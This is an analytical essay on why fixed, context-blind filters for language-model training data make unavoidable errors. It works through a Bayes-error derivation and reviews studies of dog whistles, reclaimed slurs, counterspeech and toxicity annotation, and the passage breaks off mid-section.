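# Context dependence of harmful text and the limits of fixed content filters for training data

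## What makes a text harmful, and what a training-data filter can see

A training-data filter is a rule that the developers of a language model use to decide which texts to delete before training. Language models learn facts, skills and habits of expression by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Developers do not want a model to learn all of these, so they delete text that they regard as harmful: abuse, pornography, instructions for crimes and, more recently, technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. But the harm in a text often depends on things outside it. A slur shouted at a stranger and the same slur in a court report of the incident consist of the same letters, so a rule that takes only those letters as its input must treat the two alike.

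### From web page to training data

Most training text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In late 2023 the archive held around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, and grew by three to five billion pages a month, according to Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. Nobody can read that much, so developers clean it by machine. They pick out the languages they want, use simple counts to discard pages that look like junk, remove duplicates and decide how much to take from each source. The text that remains is the pretraining data, on which they first train a model. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

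Deleting harmful text is one step in cleaning training data. Albalak and colleagues break each cleaning step into a function that gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*) and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. In the simplest case, the developer chooses a threshold *t* and deletes every text with *s*(*x*) > *t*. Information that *s* does not use cannot affect the decision.

The crudest choice for *s* is a word list. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, deleted every page that contained even one term from a list of mostly sexual words. Researchers have studied this list more than any other rule of its kind, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, note in their survey of 55 technical reports. A list of blocked sites works on addresses instead of words; the makers of RefinedWeb, another web corpus, dropped every page from the domains on their list.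 A toxicity classifier is a trained model that scores how abusive or offensive a text is. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers trained one such classifier for each of nine languages and deleted the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. (A quota of this kind deletes the same share whether a language's web pages are mostly civil or mostly vile.)

Selection by source or quality starts instead from text that the developer already trusts. BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia and a collection of books. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, then favoured web pages that resembled them. Such selection removes harmful text only as a by-product, and it introduces other judgements about which text to keep. When researchers rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on high school newspapers,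 it gave higher scores to those from wealthier and more urban areas.

Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most of the leading laboratories do some filtering for safety, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists several developers who have publicly said they do. However, outsiders know few details. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that few developers release their filtering code, and that the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, did not mention a filter for harmful text.

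Any of these rules can delete harmless text (wrongful deletion, or a false positive) or keep harmful text (missed harm, or a false negative). *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of wrongful deletion from Common Crawl. Automatic systems flagged a reviewer's admiring sentence about a lesbian character and an African-American drag queen, but human annotators would have kept it. The paper's sample also contained advice to switch off antivirus and firewall protection after downloading a pirated program. A list of slurs or sexual terms does not catch this advice because it contains neither.

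A filter with a lower threshold *t* removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Researchers therefore report both precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The information used to compute the score limits how high both can be at once. For any given information, there is a lowest possible error rate, called the error floor.

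### Harm to a reader and harm through training

"Harmful" can mean that a text hurts the people who read it or the people it is about. It can also mean that training on the text makes a model more harmful. People debating filters often confuse these two meanings, but a text can be harmful in either sense without being harmful in the other.

A page of insults may well hurt a reader, but a model trained without insults is poorly equipped to recognise them. Albalak and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers filtered pretraining data with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The resulting models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at detecting it. Whether the filtering reduced harm depends on whether the developer wanted a polite chatbot or a moderation tool.

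A virology paper doesn't harm its readers, but a model trained on thousands of such papers might help someone grow a pathogen. A model can also learn from fragments of documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English pages.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harm, which a single model output causes by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. The sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model that nearly always makes its doctors male causes distributional harm. The paper is about model outputs, but the distinction also applies to training text. If nearly all the doctors in a corpus were male, a filter that judged each sentence separately would find nothing to delete.

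A model may also need to know harmful material in order to respond to it properly, for instance by refusing. The evidence on this is mixed. Rathi and Radford review earlier work on toxicity, which found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to behave well when users sent them toxic requests. In their own experiments, they filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. Perhaps the results differ because toxicity is a manner of speaking and medicine is a body of knowledge. Either way, a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

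Developers train toxicity classifiers on texts that people have marked as biased, abusive or violent. A classifier's score therefore estimates how a human annotator would judge a text. Developers who filter training data use this score to guess how training on the text would affect a model.

### Kinds of context

Context here means whatever lies outside the passage being judged. Rauh and colleagues divide it into three kinds. One is textual context, the surrounding text, which they illustrate with a programmer's complaint: "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." Together the sentences are harmless, but the second reads as a call for murder if the first is removed.

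Filters routinely make cuts like this. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective API on whole web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and giving the page the highest score of any piece, regardless of what the rest of the page was about.

Application context is what the model is used for. A violent detail that belongs in the summary of a news article would be out of place in a customer service chat. Social context includes culture, geography, history and the people involved. A word that is a slur when an outsider says it can be a friendly form of address among members of the group it targets.

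Whether a text is harmful also depends on the writer's intent. Mendu and colleagues sort web pages on harmful subjects into "topical" pages, which discuss the harm, and "toxic" pages, which promote it or give instructions for it. A clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical and a forum that encourages anorexia is toxic, though the two share much of their vocabulary. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of large web corpora and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. If these estimates are roughly right, a filter that recognises only a page's subject will delete many topical pages along with the toxic ones.

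Whether a text is harmful also depends on its audience. John Stuart Mill gave the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor should go unmolested in the press, but that a speaker may deserve punishment for delivering it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, but a transcript of the words would not record who heard it, where, or what they were likely to do next.

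### Words that people mention, and words as acts

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker who says "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while one who says "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives these examples and explains why the distinction is hard to make. Quotation marks are an unreliable guide because writers may use italics or nothing instead, and speech has no obvious equivalent. A writer can also use and mention the same words at once. A reporter who writes that the court said the law "makes no sense" uses those words to state the court's view and also attributes the exact wording to the court.

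For filters, the distinction between using and mentioning hateful language matters most with counterspeech, which quotes or describes hateful views in order to oppose them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that systems that miss this distinction censor such text. It also cautions that people can use the form of counterspeech to harass political opponents, so a filter that spares everything in that form will spare some abuse.

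Whether mentioning an offensive word makes it harmless is disputed. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that a slur still offends under negation, in reported speech, inside quotation marks and even when someone merely displays it. They argue that the offense does not come from the word's meaning, because quoting a word normally suspends its meaning. They point out that even unrelated words can offend if they sound like a slur. One instructor caused an outcry by saying a Mandarin filler word that resembles an English slur, despite first explaining which word was coming.

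If Stojnić and Lepore are right, a word list is more reasonable than it looks, because it reacts to a word's form, and the form of a slur can offend even when the word is only mentioned. But they expressly deny that every such mention is wrong, and they reject blanket censorship. Their evidence also concerns people who hear or read slurs, so it leaves open what a model learns from a history book that quotes one.

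A second idea from the philosophy of language is that saying something performs an act, and the words alone do not determine which act. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes these as the same content with different force. Some acts also require the speaker to have a certain standing, so a passer-by who announces a ship's new name has not named it.

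The encyclopedia entry rejects the idea that the force is a hidden part of the content, which a close enough reading of the text would recover. If the speaker's full sentence were "I predict that you'll be more punctual", the speaker would still have to put that sentence forward with some force. That force would need a further hidden clause, and so on without end.

Filtering can still be useful, because wording is often excellent evidence of what a writer was doing, and most threats are worded like threats. But a filter has to infer this from incomplete evidence, even when it has every word the writer wrote.

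### A matter of degree

Some content is harmful in itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists child sexual abuse material among the content that developers should remove from fine-tuning data, and that judgment doesn't depend on the writer's purpose or intended audience. The list also includes personal information and copyrighted works, but the objection to these depends largely on who published the text and with whose permission.

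Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages, then tested a long prompt for the model GPT-4 Omni against the labels. Precision was 0.89 and recall 0.87 on toxic sexual content, but only 0.73 and 0.61 on hate and violence. The researchers attribute the drop to pages that report someone's hateful statement without endorsing it. The sample had only about forty toxic pages of each kind, and vaguer definitions of hate may explain part of the gap. Still, their explanation is plausible, because pornography is mostly recognisable from the page, while whether a page is hateful depends largely on the writer's attitude to the words on it.

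Some developers now label such cases separately. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model that judges prompts or answers as safe or unsafe while another model is in use, has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. A filter that can only keep or delete text cannot treat these cases separately.

### Context-blind filters and fixed filters

Filters can be limited in two ways. A context-blind filter keeps or deletes a passage by looking at that passage alone. A fixed filter uses a rule and a threshold that the developers set once, before training, for every later use of the model. Many filters are both. For example, the 5% cut in *Apertus* depends on the text of each document and happens before anyone has used the model.

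A filter can be fixed without being context-blind in the strict sense. A list of blocked sites, for example, excludes pages based on where they come from, which is a fact outside the passage. The reverse is also possible. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 labeled toxic text instead of removing it, and used the labels at a later stage. Such labels may be based on the passage alone, but the developers can still decide what to do with the text.

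The two limits need different remedies. A developer can reduce context-blindness by giving the filter the whole page, the site, the author and the date. This does not help with the other limit, because the application context does not exist yet. Nobody can tell from a web page whether the finished model will tutor ten-year-olds or sort abusive messages for moderators, and one model may do both. Postponing the decision until the application is known helps with that, but it does not correct a label that was based on a sentence read without the rest of its page.

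Social media companies face a similar problem. The 33 moderation professionals in the workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) wanted moderation to be both consistent and contextual, but these aims are in tension. A fixed rule makes consistency easy. The companies' problem is milder because they can quickly restore a post removed by mistake, whereas a developer who discovers that a filter deleted the wrong texts has to train the model again to recover what was lost.

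## Why a filter that reads only the text must make errors

A filter that reads only the text must sometimes misjudge words whose harm depends on the setting. A short probability argument proves this and gives the size of the unavoidable error, which can range from zero to large depending on the texts.

### The argument step by step

Let *x* be a passage and *c* its context. Let *h*(*x*, *c*) equal 1 if the passage is harmful in that context and 0 if it is not. A context-blind filter receives only *x*, so it has to treat every occurrence of *x* alike. The text alone can reveal at most the probability η(*x*) that the passage is harmful, given the contexts in which it occurs. This probability is 0 for a passage that is harmless everywhere, 1 for a passage that is harmful everywhere, and between 0 and 1 for the rest.

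A context-blind filter can remove all harm only by deleting every passage *x* with η(*x*) above zero. Some occurrences of such a passage are harmful, and the filter can catch those only by deleting the harmless occurrences too. Few developers would want to delete so much, because very ordinary sentences can be harmful in some contexts. For example, "See you on Friday" is a threat when it comes from someone under a court order to stay away.

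A developer who tolerates some missed harm can aim for the fewest errors instead. Keeping *x* is an error with probability η(*x*), and deleting it is an error with probability 1 − η(*x*). The best rule deletes *x* when η(*x*) is above one half and keeps it when η(*x*) is below. The chance of error is then the smaller of the two probabilities. (Deleting a random share of the occurrences doesn't help, since the resulting error rate always lies between those of keeping them all and deleting them all.) The error floor is the average of this smaller probability over all passages:

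error floor = average of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to work from 1968.

A better classifier can approach the floor but cannot get below it. A larger model may well pick up clues in the wording that a smaller one misses, but η(*x*) is based on every word in the passage, so the floor already reflects those clues. Lowering the floor requires information from outside the passage, such as the name of the site or the preceding paragraph. Extra information cannot raise the floor, because the filter could ignore it. It lowers the floor only if it changes the best decision for some passages.

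### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 passages, 900,000 are never harmful, 10,000 are always harmful, and 90,000 are ambiguous, each harmful in 20% of contexts. The corpus then contains 28,000 harmful passages, of which 18,000 are ambiguous. A filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish those 18,000 from the 72,000 ambiguous passages that are harmless in their context.

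| Rule | Missed harm | Wrongful deletions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 28,000 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Delete only the clear cases | 18,000 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Delete the clear and the ambiguous cases | 0 | 72,000 | 7.2% |

The lowest error rate a text-only filter can reach is 1.8%, and it gets there by deleting only the clear cases of harm. At that rate, it still misses 64% of the harmful passages. The error rate is low because harm is rare, and even a filter that deleted nothing would have an error rate of only 2.8%.

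Counting errors also gives a missed harm and a wrongful deletion equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. In Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, so it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

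For a filter, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, a wrongful deletion costs *W* and a missed harm costs *M*. Keeping a passage has an expected cost of η(*x*) × *M*, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − η(*x*)) × *W*. Deletion is cheaper when

η(*x*) > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is one half, as before. In the example, η(*x*) is 0.2 for the ambiguous group, so deleting the group is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than four times as bad as a wrongful deletion. At exactly four times, the 18,000 missed harms are as bad in total as the 72,000 wrongful deletions. A developer worried about bomb-making instructions could easily set the ratio far above four, but such a ratio is harder to justify for rude words.

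The rule assumes that the filter's score is a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't. Harmful text is rare, so developers may train a classifier on a mixture with a far larger share of harmful examples than the web has. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the scores when the share of positive examples changes but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. If a classifier trained on a half-harmful mixture gives a passage a score of 0.9, the formula corrects this to a probability of about 0.21 in the invented corpus, where 2.8% of passages are harmful. A filter that deletes everything with a score above 0.9 would therefore remove many passages that are about as doubtful as the ambiguous group, though its developer may believe that it removes only near-certain harm.

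If the filter also knew the source of each page, it might be able to split the ambiguous group into 20,000 passages, of which 14,000 (70%) are harmful, and 70,000 passages, of which 4,000 (about 5.7%) are harmful. The total number of harmful passages would be the same, but the filter could now delete the smaller group, wrongly removing 6,000 harmless passages, and keep the larger, missing 4,000 harmful ones. The floor would fall from 1.8% to 1.0%, and the filter would catch 24,000 of the 28,000 harmful passages, up from 10,000.

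A weaker signal might achieve nothing by this measure. If the source split the ambiguous group into halves that were harmful 30% and 10% of the time, the best decision would still be to keep both, and the floor would stay at 1.8%. But whether the signal is useful also depends partly on how the developer weighs the two kinds of error. If keeping a harmful text were five times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the threshold for deletion would be about 17%, and the filter should delete the first half and keep the second.

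### One deletion for many uses

A separate argument against fixed filters holds even if nothing about the text is hidden from the filter. A developer usually filters once, but people then use the model for many purposes, and the purpose affects how serious each of the two errors is. The best threshold depends on how serious each error is, so a single threshold will be wrong for some uses.

Suppose that people will use a model trained on the invented corpus both to tutor children and to summarise news. For the tutor, a missed harm counts ten times as much as a wrongful deletion, while for the news tool the two count equally. The filter should then delete passages whose probability of being harmful is above about 9% for the tutor and 50% for the news tool. The ambiguous passages have a 20% probability, so the tutor's training data should exclude them and the news tool's should include them.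 If a wrongful deletion counts as one unit, separate decisions give a weighted error of 72,000 units for the tutor and 18,000 for the news tool, or 90,000 in all. Deleting the group for both uses gives 144,000, and keeping it for both gives 198,000.

Different uses of training data can require opposite decisions about the same page. For example, a polite chatbot is better off without insults that a moderation tool needs. Even someone who knew everything about such a page's author, purpose and audience would therefore have no single right answer to whether to delete it.

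Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities, then computing the decision from them. A developer can follow this advice by storing the probabilities with the texts. But stored probabilities help only if the developer can still make a separate filtering decision for each use, and training a separate large model for every use is expensive.

A single training run may be able to approximate separate models for different users, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe as the gold standard in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method adds modules to a neural network and updates them selectively, so that each specialises in one kind of material, such as virology or cybersecurity. Removing a module when the model is in use removes the corresponding ability, and the result behaves much like a model trained on filtered data. They tested this on models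 from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To offer five different sets of abilities, their method needed a fifth of the compute required to train five models on separately filtered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also notes that techniques of this kind let a developer give trusted users a model with the dangerous ability and everyone else a model without it.

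If this works for the largest models, it answers much of the argument from many uses, because that argument is against making only one decision. But it does not remove the error floor, because somebody still has to sort the training texts into modules, and a rule that sorts by the words alone will misclassify ambiguous texts just as a filter does.

There is also a case for filtering strictly despite the many uses. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. In such cases developers care about which abilities users can reach, but filtering changes which abilities the model has at all. They still consider filtering the safer option, because the safeguards that developers add after training are not yet robust. They also found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.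 A developer could therefore teach the removed material to the finished model fairly efficiently, without starting again, while an adversary would find this quite expensive. If that holds, wrongful deletion is partly reversible and should be weighted less heavily than a permanent error. This argument is strongest where the developer knows what the filter removed, because a developer who never notices a gap won't repair it.

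### How large the floor is

The derivation does not show that the floor is above zero. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the Bayes error is zero when the two classes are completely separable. For a filter, the classes are separable if every passage is either harmful in all the contexts where it occurs or harmless in all of them. Ishida and colleagues contrast images of handwritten digits, where a classifier had reached a test error of 0.21%, with medical images, where the floor is probably higher because even specialists disagree about the right label.

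Long documents often include the context needed to judge them. A court report has a headline, a date, the names of the parties and a sober account of who said what. A filter that receives all of this can classify a slur on the second page with little uncertainty. If the developer splits the report into pieces, the filter loses that information and the floor on its error rate rises. The floor therefore depends on what the developer counts as a passage, and keeping documents whole is one of the easiest ways to lower it.

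(For a long page, η(*x*) needs some care. Such a page may occur only once, so nobody can count how often it is harmful. The probability has to refer to the different ways in which a page with those words could have come about.)

However long a text is, it may not reveal the writer's intent or how the model will later be used, so the lowest error rate a text-only filter can reach has to be measured.

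Researchers can use the formula to estimate the floor. They ask several people whether each passage is harmful, treat the share who say yes as an estimate of η(*x*), and average the smaller of the yes and no shares across passages. Ishida and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased when the probabilities are exact. The calculation requires only the shares, not a trained classifier or the passages themselves.

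With real annotators, the estimated floor can be too low. If one person labels each passage, every share is 0 or 1, so the smaller share is always 0 and the estimated floor is zero whatever the true value. With three independent annotators, each with a 20% chance of saying yes, the expected smaller share is 16%, so the estimated floor in the invented example would be 1.44% instead of 1.8%. Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as the number of annotators grows, and faster when few items are close to evenly split. For 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, their bound on the estimate's error is 0.00276, while an earlier bound was 0.557, too large to be useful.

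The estimate can also be too high. The original labels for the same photographs came in effect from the full-size pictures, but the 50 people saw versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and disagreed about the blurry ones. The estimated floor for telling animals from other objects was higher than the 0.05% error of an actual classifier, which is impossible for a true floor. Ushio and colleagues show how to correct such estimates if the distorted shares still rank the items correctly and each item also has one label from the original process.

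Annotators who judge a sentence without its page lack information that a filter reading the whole page has, so their disagreement will overstate that filter's minimum error rate. But if all the annotators imagine the same setting for a sentence, they will give it the same label even though it is harmful in other settings. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that context is irrelevant, so researchers also run experiments that show people the same text with and without context.

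### Real ambiguity and annotators' mistakes

Annotators get tired, misread and press the wrong button. Counting these mistakes as ambiguity makes the estimate of the floor too high. Suppose that annotators of the invented corpus gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, at random. The 910,000 clear passages would all look slightly ambiguous, and even with very many annotators per passage, the estimated floor would be 6.6% instead of 1.8%. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on labelling online toxicity, separates intrinsic disagreement from unintended disagreement and discusses ways to reduce the unintended kind.

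One way to tell them apart is to ask the same person twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, using about 100,000 repeated judgments in a public set of 1.8 million online comments. Between 4 and 10 people had judged whether each comment was toxic. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* can be estimated from how often people contradict themselves. Among comments that 55 to 60% of people had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *p* about 18%. For all comments, the average was about 12%.

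The researchers then removed the estimated slips and measured the remaining disagreement. They compared each person's stable opinion with an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Its precision was 0.77 and its recall was 0.49. That recall means that about half of all stable judgments that a comment was toxic were about comments that most people considered acceptable. Without the correction for slips, the figures would have been 0.71 and 0.41, so slips explain only a modest part of the disagreement. On a standard language task, deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, the same kind of ideal classifier was right 99.7% of the time.

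This is good evidence that people really differ about toxicity, but Gordon and colleagues measure the limit on how often a classifier can agree with individuals, which is not quite the same as the limit on a training-data filter's accuracy. A developer doesn't have to agree with everyone and can adopt a written policy, which a filter might in principle apply without error. It is doubtful, though, that a policy would settle the hard cases. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

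Giving annotators the context does not settle every case either. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people label each of several thousand Reddit comments, always with the conversation shown. For 47 English comments, they then reviewed the disagreements about what exactly the comment implied. Depending on the question, the annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of these comments. After they corrected their errors and set aside differences between equally correct answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining disagreements, the annotators interpreted the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid.

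The sample is small and contains only comments whose annotators had already agreed that there was a toxic implication, so it provides little evidence of how often people disagree about whether there is one. Still, it shows that much apparent ambiguity disappears on a second look, while some remains even among careful readers who have the whole conversation. In those remaining cases, it is unclear whether *h*(*x*, *c*) has a single correct value, which is a problem for the derivation as well as for the filter.

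### Masnick's "impossibility theorem"

People who work on social media often make the broader claim that "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well," which Mike Masnick proposed in Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019). He named it after Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting systems, but said he would not formalise it.

Masnick gives three reasons. First, people whose posts a company removes will nearly always object. Second, moderation depends on subjective judgments that need a great deal of context, and rules applied at scale leave little room for it. When he asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, they did not agree unanimously on any. Third, even a small error rate produces many mistakes at scale. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photographs a day, so 99.9% accuracy would still mean 350,000 mistakes daily.

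Only Masnick's point about context resembles the error-floor argument. A decision isn't an error just because people object to it, and multiplying an error rate by 350 million doesn't show that the rate cannot fall. Masnick also never defines "well", so it is hard to say what evidence would refute him. He seems to mean that large groups of people will always be dissatisfied, which is a plausible prediction about people.

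The derivation makes a narrower claim than Masnick's and proves it. It starts from stated assumptions and gives a number, which may be zero, whereas Masnick's conclusion is supposed to hold for every large platform. The formal impossibility results about filters from computability theory and cryptography differ from both, since they don't rely on missing context. Masnick still writes in the Techdirt post that companies can do better than they do, and he objects mainly to politicians and journalists who expect a standard that nobody can reach.

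## How often context changes the judgment: coded words, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

The number of errors a context-blind filter makes depends on how often the same words are harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Researchers have collected thousands of examples, from code words that pass as ordinary vocabulary to slurs that friends use affectionately, but these collections can't show how common such cases are because the researchers went looking for them. Experiments in which people judge randomly chosen comments with and without the surrounding conversation give better evidence, and they found that context reversed about one judgment in twenty. Even so, in one experiment more than half of the comments that people found toxic in context had seemed harmless without it.

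### Ordinary words with a second meaning

A dog whistle is an expression that means one thing to most people and something else, often hateful, to a small group who know the code. To some antisemites "cosmopolitan" means "Jewish", while most listeners hear only "worldly", so a speaker can deny having mentioned Jews. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 such expressions, mostly from the United States.

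They then tested whether the codes get past a toxicity classifier. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled in the target group using its ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API scored the dog-whistle versions as less toxic on average than the other two. It also scored the slurs lower on average than the ordinary names, perhaps because it did not recognise some slurs as names for groups. The rest of each sentence was just as hateful in all three versions, so a better classifier could have caught many of them from the text alone, which makes the result evidence of a weak classifier more than of a high error floor.

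Adding the glossary to a word list would not solve the problem. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most entries also have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. Some people, for example, use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as antisemitic dog whistles.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough estimate of how often the glossary's terms are used as code. The study searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the terms and found about seven million matches. It used GPT-4 to classify a sample of 100,000 matches three times each, and kept only the 16,550 passages labelled as coded every time. A manual check of 400 of these found that about 85% were correct, so at least 14% or so of the sampled matches were coded. The true share is probably higher, because the method discards any coded passage that GPT-4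 did not label as coded all three times. A filter that deleted every match would remove the coded uses along with a great deal of writing about monetary policy.

Codes also change. In 1988 a group supporting George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who used Horton's name that year were extremely conservative. After critics called the advertisement racist, the name soon became more common among liberal speakers, presumably because they were condemning it. Kruk and colleagues found a newer shift on Reddit. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some people there used it to mean liberals. A filter that uses a fixed list misses new codes and keeps deleting words that have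 stopped being codes.

Most people are poor at spotting dog whistles. When Kruk and colleagues showed crowd workers sentences, half of which contained one, the workers were right 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model in that 2024 test, a long-superseded version of Google's Gemini, was right 87% of the time. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a test of somewhat newer models on coded phrases in Chinese online reviews, such as the one in its title. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision. Reviewers' codes may be easier or harder to read than those of hate groups, so the test is only a rough guide.

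A model can learn a code only if its training data contain it. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, now an old model, what the glossary's terms meant. It gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a plain question, and in 54% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted that the meaning was secret. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 had learned the codes either from extremist writing or from articles that expose them. Filtering out both kinds of text would probably make a model worse at recognising the codes.

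### Hate without hateful words

Other hateful texts contain no coded words and work by sarcasm or insinuation. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, removed those with obvious slurs or insults, and asked three crowd workers to label each of the rest. By majority vote, 4,909 tweets were implicitly hateful, 933 were explicitly hateful and 13,291 were not hateful. The researchers chose the accounts for their hatefulness and removed most of the explicit tweets first, so these proportions don't describe Twitter as a whole. But they show how much hate can remain after a filter has removed tweets with obvious slurs or insults.

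Some of the tweets are hateful only because of who posted them. For example, a headline about three Muslims convicted of a crime may be an accurate report in a newspaper, but on a hate group's feed it portrays Muslims as criminals. The sentence "I like him and he's white" is offensive because it implies "I like him because he's white".

ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. A quarter depended on how the tweet presented a person or group, as the headline does, while 15% used coded symbols and another 15% used irony. Current models would surely catch more of the irony than that 2021 classifier did, but no model could classify the headline reliably without knowing where it appeared.

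### Who is speaking, and about whose words

People sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at their own group and use it with affection or pride. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test from such uses. They started with tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked apparently friendly uses of slurs that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and inserted different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each sentence would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and whether it would be if the author did not.

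Five language models did worst on sentences that showed signs of coming from a member of the group the slur targets. On those sentences, the large language models among them had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of at most 0.24 out of 1. Prompting them to reason about the author's identity helped only a little. These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

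The test also exaggerates the problem in some ways. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that a classifier had already scored as toxic. Their instructions defined most kinds of harm as acts by an "outgroup member", so the annotators' ratings were bound to depend on the author. F1 also tends to be low when few of the texts are harmful, because even a modest number of false alarms outnumbers the correct detections. The study is good evidence that the author's identity can reverse a judgment, but it cannot show how often this happens.

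Dialect raises a similar difficulty. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African-American English offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A classifier trained on labels from annotators who lack this information will learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. Sometimes people also use a phrase from a dialect to mock its speakers. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "baby mama", a phrase from African-American English that some white speakers now use as a racist dog whistle.

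Even a capable model can misclassify counterspeech. When Kruk and colleagues checked the passages that GPT-4 had labelled as coded, most of the remaining errors were counterspeech. One was a 2001 speech in which Representative Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims feared an American war against Islam. She invoked the coded meaning of "terrorist" to criticise it, but GPT-4 put her speech in the same class as one by a senator who, in the researchers' judgment, used the code in earnest. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* warns that writers can also hide their real intention by mentioning words rather than using them.

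Simpler filters do far worse with such material. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as educational or encouraging ones, around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's own guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context. The researchers chose the phrases to provoke the filter, so its error rate on ordinary chat must be much lower.

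### Comments with and without their conversation

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tried to measure how often context matters in ordinary discussion. They took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the comment. A separate group also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. Each group gave every comment three judgments, and the majority decided its label.

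The two groups disagreed about 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine comments were toxic only in context and four were toxic only without it:

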